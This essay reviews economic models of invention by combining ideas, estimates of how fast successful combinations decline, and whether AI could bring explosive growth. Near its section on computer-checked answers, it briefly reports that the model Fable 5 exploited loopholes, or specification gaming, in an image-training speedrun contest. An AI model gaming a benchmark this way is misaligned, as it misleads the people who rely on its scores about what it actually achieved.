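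Most combinations make bad components. Among combinations of up to five parts that occur in at least one product, the share that increased the number of products people could make was 3.4% for letters, 0.015% for ingredients and 44% for drugs. Between 97% and 99% of these helpful combinations were complete products, not fragments of products. When Fink and Teimouri converted the best available pair into a component 20 times in a row, the number of products people could make rose by a factor of between two and 28.

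Reusing finished products can therefore raise success rates as goods accumulate, which would lower θ. But the factor of up to 28 is a best case, because it comes from choosing each new component using the full list of successful products, which inventors don't have. The loss from adding poor components is also evidence against models in which each new good is as useful a component as the last.

### Two centuries of patent codes

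Patents cover far more of technology than recipes do. US examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) treated these codes as components and counted how often inventors combined them between 1790 and 2010. By 2010 there were about 161,000 codes. Across the whole period, 77% of patents had at least two codes. Patents with a single code fell from nearly half of the total in the nineteenth century to about 12% by 2010.

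About 60% of new patents had a set of classification codes that no earlier patent had, and this share hardly changed in almost 200 years. It is the share of successes that were new combinations, so it doesn't measure how often new combinations succeed.

Inventors have patented only a tiny share of the possible combinations. Sixty percent of about 8 million patents is 4.8 million different combinations. The codes form 13 billion pairs, so if every patented combination were a pair, inventors would have patented one possible pair in 2,700. If every one were a triple, they would have patented about one possible triple in 145 million. The unpatented combinations include both those that don't work and those that nobody has tried. Youn and colleagues give exploding prosthetics and espresso-making toothbrushes as examples of combinations that would be of little use.

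Inventors don't try combinations at random. Youn and colleagues estimate that with 10,000 codes, random search would repeat an earlier combination about once in 10,000 tries, but 40% of real patents repeat one. The combinations that inventors choose to test probably succeed much more often than possible combinations as a whole, and their success rate could stay high for a long time while the overall rate falls.

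The codes also differ greatly in how often inventors use them, and a code's age hardly predicts its use. This suggests that some technologies combine more readily than others. In the simulation by Steel and colleagues, by contrast, the most productive goods were ahead mainly because they had arrived early.

The patent data provide little evidence about θ, because the number of components barely changed. Patents, codes and combinations grew together until about 1870. After that the number of codes levelled off, while patents and combinations kept increasing. Part of the slowdown may come from how examiners assign codes. When they create a code, they also apply it to older patents that used the same technology, so a recent code can have a nineteenth-century starting date. The newest technologies may also not have codes yet. But *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems*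 (2024) describes a similar slowdown in other systems, such as Heaps' law, in which new words appear less often as a text gets longer.

Other studies of US patents find that novelty is falling. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, found that patents had made fewer and fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s. Clancy's explanation is that researchers learn from earlier successes which components go well together, and that they can exhaust, or "fish out", the pool of ideas unless new connections replenish it. *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention* likewise concludes that reuse of existing capabilities recently overtook recombination as the source of novelty in most inventions.

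These findings can be compatible with a steady 60%, depending on what counts as new. A patent can be the first to list codes A, B and C together even if earlier patents had already combined A with B, B with C and A with C. Patents list more codes on average than they used to, so the full set can more easily be new even when every pair in it is familiar. Youn and colleagues also found some narrowing since the years after the Second World War, when about 30% of multi-code patents drew all their codes from one broad class. That share has since returned to about half, its level before 1930.

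### Inside anti-allergic drugs

Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas also used patent classes to measure combinations in 2013, but these classes describe technologies from the outside. Teng looks at what products physically contain. An algorithm broke down 13,786 anti-allergic drugs, which 310 firms developed between 1990 and 2010, into 1,044 distinct functional groups. A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug had. It counts as a combination if all its groups were known but the firm had never put them together, and as a refinement otherwise.

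Over the two decades, the share of combinations rose from 68% to 82% and the share of novel drugs fell from 20% to 8%. Firms patented about 650 drugs a year throughout. If a drug counts as a combination only when no firm had put its groups together before, the average share of combinations over the period is 65% instead of 79%.

The steady total fits Teng's account, in which recombination makes up for scarcer ingredients, but it also fits the opposite account, in which firms neglected the search for new groups because recombination was easier. The model can't be used to choose between them because it assumes the scarcity. As the pool of known groups expands in the model, a group that is new to one firm is more likely to be one that another firm already has. Rewards for new groups then speed up growth only in the short run, while rewards for recombination raise it permanently.

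This result depends on each new drug being, on average, as large an improvement as the last. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, the stock market valued patents on novel drugs 183% above those on refinements. The premium over refinements was 95% for combinations that used another firm's groups and 73% for those that used only the firm's own. Teng attributes the gap to the future drugs that a new group makes possible. If combinations are also smaller improvements, growth would slow as they make up a larger share of new drugs.

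The data allow a rough estimate of θ because firms know different numbers of functional groups. In the pair model, new goods rise as M^(2−θ), so if 1% more components go with e% more new goods, θ is 2 − e. Teng finds that a firm that has used 1% more groups patents 1.07% more drugs over the next five years, or 0.88% more after adjusting for the number of drugs it has already patented. These figures imply a θ of about 0.9 and 1.1, respectively. The adjusted estimate has a standard error of 0.25, so it is compatible with a θ from about 0.6 to 1.6.

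For runaway growth, however, new components matter more than new drugs, because a new drug made from known groups gives chemists no new group to work with. A firm with 1% more groups adds only 0.33% more new ones, or 0.47% with the same adjustment, which puts θ between 1.5 and 1.7. Most of these groups are new only to the firm. All the estimates are correlations across firms, and firms that know more groups may also have larger research budgets or better chemists. Evidence from the whole market suggests a higher θ, above 2 if research effort stayed the same, because the number of groups known to chemists kept rising while the yearly number of entirely new ones fell sharply.

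### Falling research productivity

A less direct approach compares research spending with economic growth. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used it in a 2020 paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find. As Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, describe the method, it assumes that

growth rate of ideas = δ × H × A^(−β)

where A is the stock of ideas, H is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If β is above 0, each researcher adds less to the growth rate as ideas accumulate. With a fixed number of researchers, this is the pair model with θ equal to 1 + β. Any positive β therefore puts θ above 1, the threshold below which growth blows up.

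Bloom and colleagues measure the growth of ideas by productivity growth. If productivity growth is steady, research (H) must rise just fast enough to offset the fall in A^(−β), so β equals the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of productivity. In Fort and colleagues' data, US firms' real spending on research and development (R&D) has tripled since the late 1970s, while growth in sales per worker has stayed relatively flat. Tripling in 40 years is about 2.7% a year. If productivity grew by 2% a year, β would be about 1.4 and θ about 2.4.

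This estimate depends on two assumptions, and changing either could change it a great deal. One is that tripling R&D triples the number of ideas produced from the same stock. Fort and colleagues found that when a firm spent 1% more on R&D in the 2010s, it obtained only about 0.48% more patents. If that were true of the whole economy, tripling R&D would yield 69% more ideas.

The other assumption is that productivity is proportional to the number of ideas. Productivity would instead rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of goods if people used only the best pair and the values of pairs had an exponential tail. Steady productivity growth would then require the number of goods to grow faster and faster. The table shows both alternatives over the same 40 years, with the logarithmic case starting from 100,000 goods.

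| How productivity depends on the number of goods | θ if tripling R&D triples new ideas | θ if tripling R&D gives 69% more |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Logarithmic | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The same record of spending and growth therefore fits values both above and below 1. In the logarithmic case, the stock of goods would have grown more than a millionfold in 40 years, which is hard to believe for ordinary products but easier to believe for designs or pieces of software.

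Fort and colleagues also question whether ideas have become harder to find. They linked patents to nearly every US firm with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per R&D dollar fell among publicly listed firms, which earlier studies relied on, but rose across all firms. Breakthrough patents per dollar rose in both groups. The gain in patents from 1% more R&D almost doubled, from 0.26% to 0.48%. However, firms' average growth declined after accounting for growth in their patents. This decline could therefore come from changes in regulation or competition, or from firms learning less from one another's ideas.

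If patents are the goods, this implies that θ is below 2, because new patents per R&D dollar can rise as patents accumulate only if β is below 1. The inference assumes that nothing besides the accumulation of patents made patenting easier. Firms may have started to patent lesser ideas, but if patents had become much less valuable, the link between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth should have weakened, and Fort and colleagues found that it did not. They caution that patents cover only some ideas, and that the others may have become harder to find.

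### What range of θ does the evidence allow?

| Evidence | Implied θ |
|---|---|
| New drugs, comparing firms that know different numbers of functional groups | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| New functional groups, comparing the same firms | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Patents per R&D dollar among all US firms | below 2 |
| R&D spending and productivity growth | 0.98 to 2.4 |

A reasonable range for θ is from slightly below 1 to about 2.5. None of the estimates that use real research records is near 0, the value that a fixed success probability implies. A θ of 0.5 would also be hard to reconcile with the steady income growth of the last 150 years. If income were proportional to the number of goods, growth would have become about 4.5 times as fast over that period. Most of the evidence suggests that θ is 1 or above, where combination alone doesn't lead to blow-up, but it can't rule out a value just below 1.

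More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range much, because the estimates differ mainly in what they count. Functional groups, patents and percentage points of productivity each relate differently to the number of goods. Research effort has also grown with the stock of goods almost everywhere, so its effect is hard to separate from that of having more components.

Because there is no record of failures, a high θ is also ambiguous. New combinations may be less promising, so that a smaller share of tests succeeds. Or they may be as promising as ever but multiply faster than the capacity to test them, which is the only reason θ settles at 1 in Weitzman's model. Cheaper testing would raise the rate of invention in both cases, but a backlog of combinations as promising as the old ones would grow only in the second.

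## How could AI change the number of combinations tested and the share that succeed?

AI could speed up invention by combination in three ways. It could help researchers find and use more existing ideas, which would give them more combinations to consider. It could predict which combinations will work, so a larger share of tests succeed. Or it could make tests cheaper, so the same budget pays for more of them.

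When money limits testing, as in Weitzman's model, better prediction and cheaper tests at first have the same effect. If a test costs $1 million and one in 100 succeeds, each new good costs $100 million. Halving the price of a test or doubling the share that succeed cuts that to $50 million. But even perfect prediction can't cut it below $1 million, the price of one test, whereas tests can keep getting cheaper.

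A one-off improvement of either kind raises the success probability without changing how fast it falls as goods accumulate. Suppose an AI system flags 90% of the pairs that would work and wrongly flags 10% of the pairs that wouldn't. If 1% of all pairs work, 8.3% of the flagged ones do. If one pair in a million works, about one flagged pair in 111,000 does. In both cases, success is eight or nine times as common among flagged pairs as among all pairs, so the decline exponent, θ, stays almost the same. Lowering θ, which could turn steady growth into blow-up, would require prediction to keep improving as the stock of goods grows.

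### How many combinations can a researcher reach?

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) combines access and prediction in one growth model. In the model, a researcher can use M^φ of the world's M ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can use 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1%, but only 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%. The falling share represents what the economist Benjamin Jones called the "burden of knowledge", the growing amount people must learn before they can add to what is known.

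The number of combinations within one researcher's reach is then

Z = 2^(M^φ)

and each researcher makes

a × (Z^ε − 1)/ε

discoveries per period, where a is a constant. The exponent ε is, for large Z, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to combinations, meaning the percentage by which discoveries rise when combinations rise by 1%. If ε is 1, a fixed share of combinations succeeds. If it is 0.5, four times as many combinations bring about twice as many discoveries. As ε approaches 0, the formula becomes a × ln Z, and each doubling of the number of combinations adds the same number of discoveries.

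The table shows discoveries per researcher when a is 1 and φ is 0.5.

| Ideas in the world | Ideas one researcher can use | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 69 | 100 | 10,230 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 693 | 102,300 | about 10^31 |

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate is proportional to discoveries divided by M. In the column for ε = 0, it falls tenfold from each row to the next. If ε is 0.01, it falls until there are about 53,000 ideas and then rises. If ε is 0.1, it starts to rise at about 530 ideas. Agrawal and colleagues show that the growth rate eventually rises without limit for any fixed ε above 0. The integral test for blow-up gives the stronger result that the stock of ideas becomes infinite at a finite date, even if the number of researchers never changes.

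### Why the elasticity falls to zero

Agrawal and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming that ε falls towards zero as ideas accumulate. They argue that the number of combinations grows so fast that the complexity eventually overwhelms any method of discovery. They also find the assumption appealing because a growth rate that rose without limit would break any reasonable growth model, and any actual economy.

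They also offer a justification based on how people search. An inventor may start from a combination that works and change one ingredient at a time. Someone with 100 usable ideas then has 100 changes to try, out of about 10^30 possible combinations. The number of changes to try rises in proportion to the number of usable ideas, as discoveries do when ε is 0. A positive ε would mean that inventors could search a larger share of the possible combinations.

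With ε at zero and R researchers, the model becomes

dM/dt = 0.69 × a × R^λ × M^φ

This is Jones's equation for the supply of ingredients, where λ again accounts for duplicated work. Ideas and income per person therefore eventually grow at λn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers.

Agrawal and colleagues miss that ε falling to zero isn't enough to produce the standard equation, because the full formula has ε × M^φ as an exponent. Suppose φ is 0.5 and ε falls from 0.1 with 100 ideas to 0.01 with a million and 0.001 with 10 billion. Discoveries per researcher still rise from 10 to about 100,000 and then to about 10^33. To get the standard equation, ε has to fall roughly as fast as the number of usable ideas rises, which here means tenfold for every hundredfold increase in M. Whether growth runs away therefore depends on whether prediction improves fast enough to keep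 up with the growing number of combinations, and the model's assumptions determine whether it does.

### Where AI enters the model

AI search tools raise φ. Agrawal and colleagues mention BenchSci, which searches millions of papers for compounds that scientists can use in experiments. They cite an estimate that the number of scientific papers grows by 8% to 9% a year, so it doubles in less than a decade. Tools that predict successful combinations, such as Atomwise's software for finding drug molecules, raise ε. AI could also raise the constant a.

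Of φ, a and ε, only φ affects long-run growth. With population growth of 1% and no duplication, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. Raising a or ε speeds up growth only temporarily, because a doesn't appear in the long-run formula and ε eventually returns to zero.

φ has a long-run effect because it is an exponent. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a researcher about four times as many usable ideas when the world has a million ideas, and 16 times as many when it has a trillion. To change long-run growth, AI tools therefore have to keep improving relative to unaided researchers. If AI gave everyone four times as many usable ideas at every date, the effect would be the same as raising a, and long-run growth wouldn't change.

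Better access and better prediction reinforce each other, as the version of the model with research teams shows. Suppose two researchers each know ten ideas, with none in common. If ε is 0.1, they make 10 discoveries each when working alone, or 20 in total, but 30 when working together. If ε is 0, they gain nothing by working together. Email and file sharing could therefore matter more once AI can search the larger set of combinations that a team has.

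The model has no separate cost of testing, so an AI system that finds promising molecules and a robot that tests molecules cheaply would both appear in it as more discoveries from the same combinations.

### Reaching for more distant ideas

AI may also change which combinations firms choose to try. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model a firm that chooses how far apart the ideas it combines should be. Distant ideas are harder to combine but more valuable when they work. At distance d, the chance of success is e^(−bd/W) and the value of success is d^η. Here b is a constant, η is between 0 and 1, and W is the power of AI in research. The distance with the highest expected value is

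d = (η/b) × W

Doubling AI power doubles the distance the firm reaches. Substituting this distance into the first formula gives a success rate of e^(−η), which doesn't depend on AI power. If η is 0.5, 61% of attempts succeed whether AI is weak or strong. Firms use the better technology to attempt harder combinations, so a steady success rate in real research wouldn't show that AI had failed to help.

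The most striking result is that the chosen distance falls to zero when AI does all the research. Each innovation then adds nothing, and growth stops. This follows from the formula for AI power:

W = m^c × s^κ × (1 − s)^(1−κ)

where m is the productivity of AI, s is the share of research tasks it performs, and c and κ are between 0 and 1. If s is 1, the last factor is zero, and so is W. The table shows the chosen distance when κ is 0.6, as a share of its maximum.

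| Share of tasks done by AI | Chosen distance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99% | 31% |
| 99.9% | 12% |
| 100% | 0% |

There is reason to doubt the last row, because the formula also gives zero distance in the first row, where people do all the research, even though people combined distant ideas long before AI existed. The formula multiplies the human and AI contributions, so research fails if either is missing. If it added them instead, firms under full automation would still reach as far as AI could on its own. Even with multiplication, the distance collapses only very close to full automation. If c is 0.5, an AI about ten times as productive would restore the maximum distance at 99% automation.

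Bazzichi and colleagues justify the formula with two effects. AI may steer researchers towards well-studied areas with plenty of data, and firms that use similar systems may get similar suggestions and duplicate each other's work. Both are plausible reasons for AI to become less useful as it takes over more research, but neither implies that its usefulness falls to zero. They also cite Aidan Toner-Rodgers's study of AI in materials research, but MIT announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in that study's data.

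In a fuller version of the model, competition also affects distance. A successful firm has a monopoly until a rival displaces it. AI helps rivals too, so the monopoly may be shorter and risky long-distance research less rewarding. This can shorten the chosen distance, but Bazzichi and colleagues note that competition alone never makes a distance of zero the best choice.

The effect on growth is less settled. As AI gets cheaper, more firms do research and each aims for shorter distances. In the first version of the paper this lowers growth, but in a revised version it raises growth because innovations arrive more often, so a narrower search doesn't necessarily slow progress.

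### Counting combinations instead of discoveries

*The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (Callaghan, 2025) uses Agrawal and colleagues' count of combinations, 2^(M^φ), to argue that AI will bring a "combinatorial knowledge explosion". Callaghan concludes that if AI gives researchers access to more knowledge, "the number of useful combinations explodes exponentially." But the formula counts all combinations, useful or not, and Callaghan doesn't multiply it by a success rate.

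The result depends on the missing rate. Suppose AI raises the number of ideas a researcher can use from 100 to 110, which multiplies the number of combinations by 1,024. If a fixed share succeeds, discoveries rise by the same factor. If ε is 0, as in the long run of the model that Callaghan borrows from, discoveries rise by 10%.

Elsewhere in the paper, Callaghan does include a probability of discovery, and assumes that it rises to nearly 1 once a field has accumulated enough knowledge. The paper doesn't connect this probability to the count of combinations. If a probability near 1 applied to every combination, a researcher with 300 usable ideas could make about 10^90 discoveries.

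Callaghan also uses Jones's theorem about the best of K recipes to argue that AI guarantees progress whatever the distribution of idea quality, even if quality has a maximum. But if there is a maximum, the best idea can only approach it. K also counts recipes that people have evaluated, so generating more ideas raises K only if people also evaluate more of them.

### Can AI choose what to test?

Better selection would save the most where each test uses a lot of resources. The forum post *TastyBench* calls good research judgement a "compute efficiency multiplier" because it gets more results from the same computing power. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that AI research agents may scale up flawed research if they can't recognise a bad proposal before using time and computing power on it.

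Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI can choose between proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Almost all the models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

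If exactly one proposal in each pair would have worked, and the researchers' preferences were always right, choosing with Fable 5 would raise the success rate from 50% to 60%. But nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers may not have preferred the ones that would succeed. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before Baig and colleagues added discussion and selected the clearest cases. The sample is also small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, so part of its difficulty may come from comparing answers to the same question.

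A more direct test is whether AI can invent something that works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents had to find a way of training AI models that worked as well as a method humans had recently invented. In the human method, which the agents had never seen, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents could run plenty of tests, so the main difficulty was probably finding the right things to test. The experiment covers only one invention, and agents might do better on others.

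In another set of experiments, the AI company Prime Intellect had agents repeatedly try to improve a measurable result in AI research. The AI models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Some made progress, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients of the most successful attempts all resembled published ones. Reusing familiar ingredients still counts as invention in a combinatorial model, so the experiments are better evidence that agents fail to combine distant ideas than that they fail to find useful combinations.

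AI companies' accounts are more favourable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. The percentage indicates how much decision-making the company delegates, but not how good the decisions are, and the few decisions that people still make may matter most.

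### When a computer can check the answer

AI's recent record is much stronger in mathematics, where AI systems solved long-standing open problems in late 2026. When a proof is written in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step.

A mathematical proof combines known results and methods, and a computer can check a formal proof cheaply, so poor choices about which proofs to try cost much less. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Finding a success then costs $100 on average if each check costs a cent, but $10 billion if each test costs $1 million. An AI system that can't tell in advance which attempts are promising may still solve a hard problem when checks cost a cent, provided that generating attempts is cheap too.

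Calculating a success rate requires a count of failed attempts as well as successful proofs. Successful proofs also don't show that AI can choose valuable questions, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem is useful.

Tests in parts of computing also take little effort because scoring is automatic, but a score is easier to cheat than a proof checker. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition program to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. As the title indicates, Fable 5 achieved the best result and exploited loopholes in the task. If some high scores come from loopholes, counting them as successes overstates the rate of invention.

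### Which channel has the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest that AI can make combinations easier to test, but mainly in fields where a computer can check the whole result, such as mathematics and some kinds of programming. Most new goods also need a physical test. A computer can screen a drug molecule in seconds, but a clinical trial still takes years, so fast screening shortens only the first stage of testing.

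For drugs and materials, prediction is therefore the more important channel. Researchers in these fields have a lot of data and a clear target, so predicting what will succeed is easier than it is with research proposals. According to studies that Bazzichi and colleagues cite, AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty and in firms with enough expertise to filter out false positives. This suggests that AI raises the success rate when people can check its suggestions, and helps less with the most unusual combinations. There is only weak evidence that AI can pick out the best ideas in open-ended research.

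There is less evidence about AI's effect on access to knowledge than about its other effects. Agrawal and colleagues give examples of search tools but don't estimate φ, and more access may not always help. Prime Intellect suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had few new ideas because they concentrated too much on existing proposals. It cut off the agents' internet access in later experiments, but they still didn't invent a fundamentally new method.

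## Do these models support forecasts of very fast growth from AI?

Forecasters usually call growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate and enough to double output in under three years. Davidson (2021) concluded that AI could plausibly cause such growth by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Both forecasts rest mainly on the idea that AI could replace human workers and that an economy can build AI systems much faster than it can raise people, and neither counts combinations of technologies.

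### An AI workforce that grows with output

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke. Higher output would pay for more AI systems instead of supporting more people, and those systems would produce more ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the loop into equations. Let A be the level of technology and R the research effort. With A in place of the stock of goods, their equation for technology is

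growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(1−θ)

where c is a constant, λ allows for duplicated work and θ is the decline exponent. AI workers count as part of capital, K, so output is A × K^β.

Suppose output doubles and the economy keeps investing the same shares of it in capital and research. Capital doubles, which multiplies output by 2^β. Research effort also doubles, which eventually raises technology by about 25%, according to an estimate by Bloom and colleagues. If β is 1, the two effects together multiply output by 2.5. Each doubling of output therefore leads to more than another doubling, and growth is hyperbolic. The same is true whenever β is above 0.68, because the two effects then multiply output by more than 2.

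The estimate behind the 25% implies a θ of about 4 if researchers never duplicate each other's work. This is higher than the earlier estimate of 2.4 because technology here means total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour don't explain, which grows more slowly than sales per worker. With a θ of 4 and a fixed research effort, growth would slow quickly. The forecast is explosive only because research effort grows with output.

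The same mechanism can operate within AI research. Ord describes models in which research effort is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of AI software. Better software then has the same effect as more researchers, which lowers the effective decline exponent from θ to θ − λ. If λ is 1 and computing power is fixed, software progress blows up when θ is below 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly states that growth slows if doubling cumulative research effort less than doubles efficiency.

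*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds links between research sectors, so that better software helps chip designers and better chips help software researchers. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

Very fast growth may not even need new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy with fixed technology that spends part of its savings on AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than

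$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. From estimates of the brain's computing power and 2023 chip prices, they put the cost at about $15,000, so saving 20% of output would be enough. A tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power would make 30% growth unlikely at those prices. But they cite a trend in which chip prices halve every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, a serious omission for an economy that also has to build houses and move goods.

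Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not. Making combinations more likely to succeed improves only research.

### Where combinations come in

According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, economic models of AI have almost always been "semi-endogenous", meaning that steady growth requires ever more research effort because ideas get harder to find. Its examples include the models of Davidson and Epoch AI, which assume an equation for technology rather than derive it from a count of combinations.

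Combinations could still explain that equation. Agrawal and colleagues obtained a version of it by assuming that the elasticity of discoveries falls to zero, and Jones used a version for the supply of ingredients. But in both cases, the assumed exponents determine whether growth runs away. Callaghan's is the only AI model in the previous section in which the number of combinations is itself a reason to expect an explosion.

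Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why inventing many new goods might not raise output much. They divide production into a fixed list of tasks, such as tilling soil. Inventors add new procedures for each task, and firms use only the cheapest. If tasks complement each other, inventing an additional task that production then requires could even lower output. In such an economy, a combinatorial explosion raises output only to the extent that it improves the tasks that hold production back.

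### What a tenfold boost would do

Suppose that output is proportional to M, the stock of goods, and is growing by 2% a year. If AI suddenly makes every combination ten times as likely to succeed, growth jumps to 20%. If nothing else changes and no goods exit, the economy then follows the path it was already on, but ten times as fast. Whether growth later speeds up or slows down therefore depends on whether it would have done so without AI.

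If θ is 0, blow-up comes in five years, compared with 50 without AI. If θ is 1, growth stays at 20% permanently. If θ is 1.5, growth starts at 20%, falls to 10% after 10 years and is back at 2% after 90. Output is by then 100 times its starting level, compared with 3.6 times without AI, so even a temporary boost to growth can make people far richer.

In the last column of the table, research effort also grows in proportion to output, as it might if firms spent a fixed share of revenue on AI researchers who never duplicated each other's work.

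| θ | Without AI | Tenfold boost, fixed research effort | Tenfold boost, research effort grows with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | blow-up in 50 years | blow-up in 5 years | blow-up in 2.5 years |
| 0.9 | blow-up in 500 years | blow-up in 50 years | blow-up in 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2% for good | 20% for good | blow-up in 5 years |
| 1.5 | 1% after 100 years | 10% after 10 years, 2% after 90 | blow-up in 10 years |
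| 2 | 1% after 50 years | 10% after 5 years, 2% after 45 | 20% for good |
| 2.4 | 1% after 36 years | 10% after 4 years, 2% after 32 | 10% after 12 years, 2% after 112 |
| 4 | 1% after 17 years | 10% after 2 years, 2% after 15 | 10% after 2.5 years, 2% after 22 |

The evidence allows values of θ from slightly below 1 to about 2.5, a range that covers nearly every outcome in the table. So even a forecaster who knew that AI would make combinations ten times as likely to succeed would not know whether to expect a singularity or a few decades of fast growth.

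The size of the boost matters most in the early years. A fifteenfold boost reaches the 30% threshold at first, but a tenfold boost doesn't. The boost's size has little effect on how long the fast growth lasts. With a θ of 1.5 and fixed research effort, growth returns to 2% after 90 years with a tenfold boost and after 99 years with a hundredfold boost.

The row for θ = 2 also describes an economy that already has more promising pairs than it can test. If the number of tests is fixed and AI makes each test ten times as likely to succeed, the economy gains a constant number of new goods each year, and growth fades. If spending on tests rises with output, growth stays at 20%. If output also rises as M^(4/3), as it does in Koppl and colleagues' model once capital catches up, that spending leads to blow-up in 15 years.

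AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose designing a new good takes 80% of the time and physically testing it takes 20%. Instant design would make invention only five times as fast, and any further speedup would require faster tests.

### Weak links

Economists call the steps that delay everything else "weak links". For example, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Weak links are central to Jones's recent work on AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of them have gone, so the large gains come late.

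Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they put at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and infinite productivity there would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise it by less than a fifth.

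In a similar model with σ at 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu find that automating 90% of tasks raises output a hundredfold, while Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold increase. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure is larger because they move all the freed workers and machines to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets ten times the resources. Under the same assumption, automating cognitive work in Jones and Tonetti's example would raise output by 78%. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how easily resources can move between tasks, for example whether an accountant can become an electrician. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than their others, partly because nobody knows what share of tasks will be hard to automate.

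Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with an equation for ideas that corresponds to a θ of 4. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of US business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the current rate, so the economy is not yet on that path.

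They support the weak-links view with an estimate that at least 87% of the growth in US business productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if no tasks had been automated after 1950. Better machines for the tasks already automated by then would have added little. The estimate is uncertain because they measured automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

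*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about growth to these bottlenecks. Optimists mostly accept that the bottlenecks exist but expect AI to remove them sooner. For this reason, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a forecaster's reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

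People who expect very fast growth from AI and people who doubt it can both be right about the mathematics. Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, explains that automating invention leads to rapidly accelerating growth only if the automation is complete or the parts that remain aren't very important. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that the last part to remain could be people checking what AI has done. Even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that is human oversight could prevent a singularity. This is similar to the limit on testing in Weitzman's model, except that the scarce resource is human attention instead of money.

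### Slow experiments

Research itself has weak links. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that because computing power for experiments is scarce in AI research, a digital researcher that uses some of it is worth running only if its ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. The article predicts that AI will eventually reach this level, perhaps soon. The evidence so far on AI's ability to choose what to test is weak.

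A shortage of computing power slows progress less if researchers can substitute thought for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies use much of their computing power for experiments, and that a shortage of it for training could also hold back new models. If experiments and thought are strong complements, a million extra digital researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

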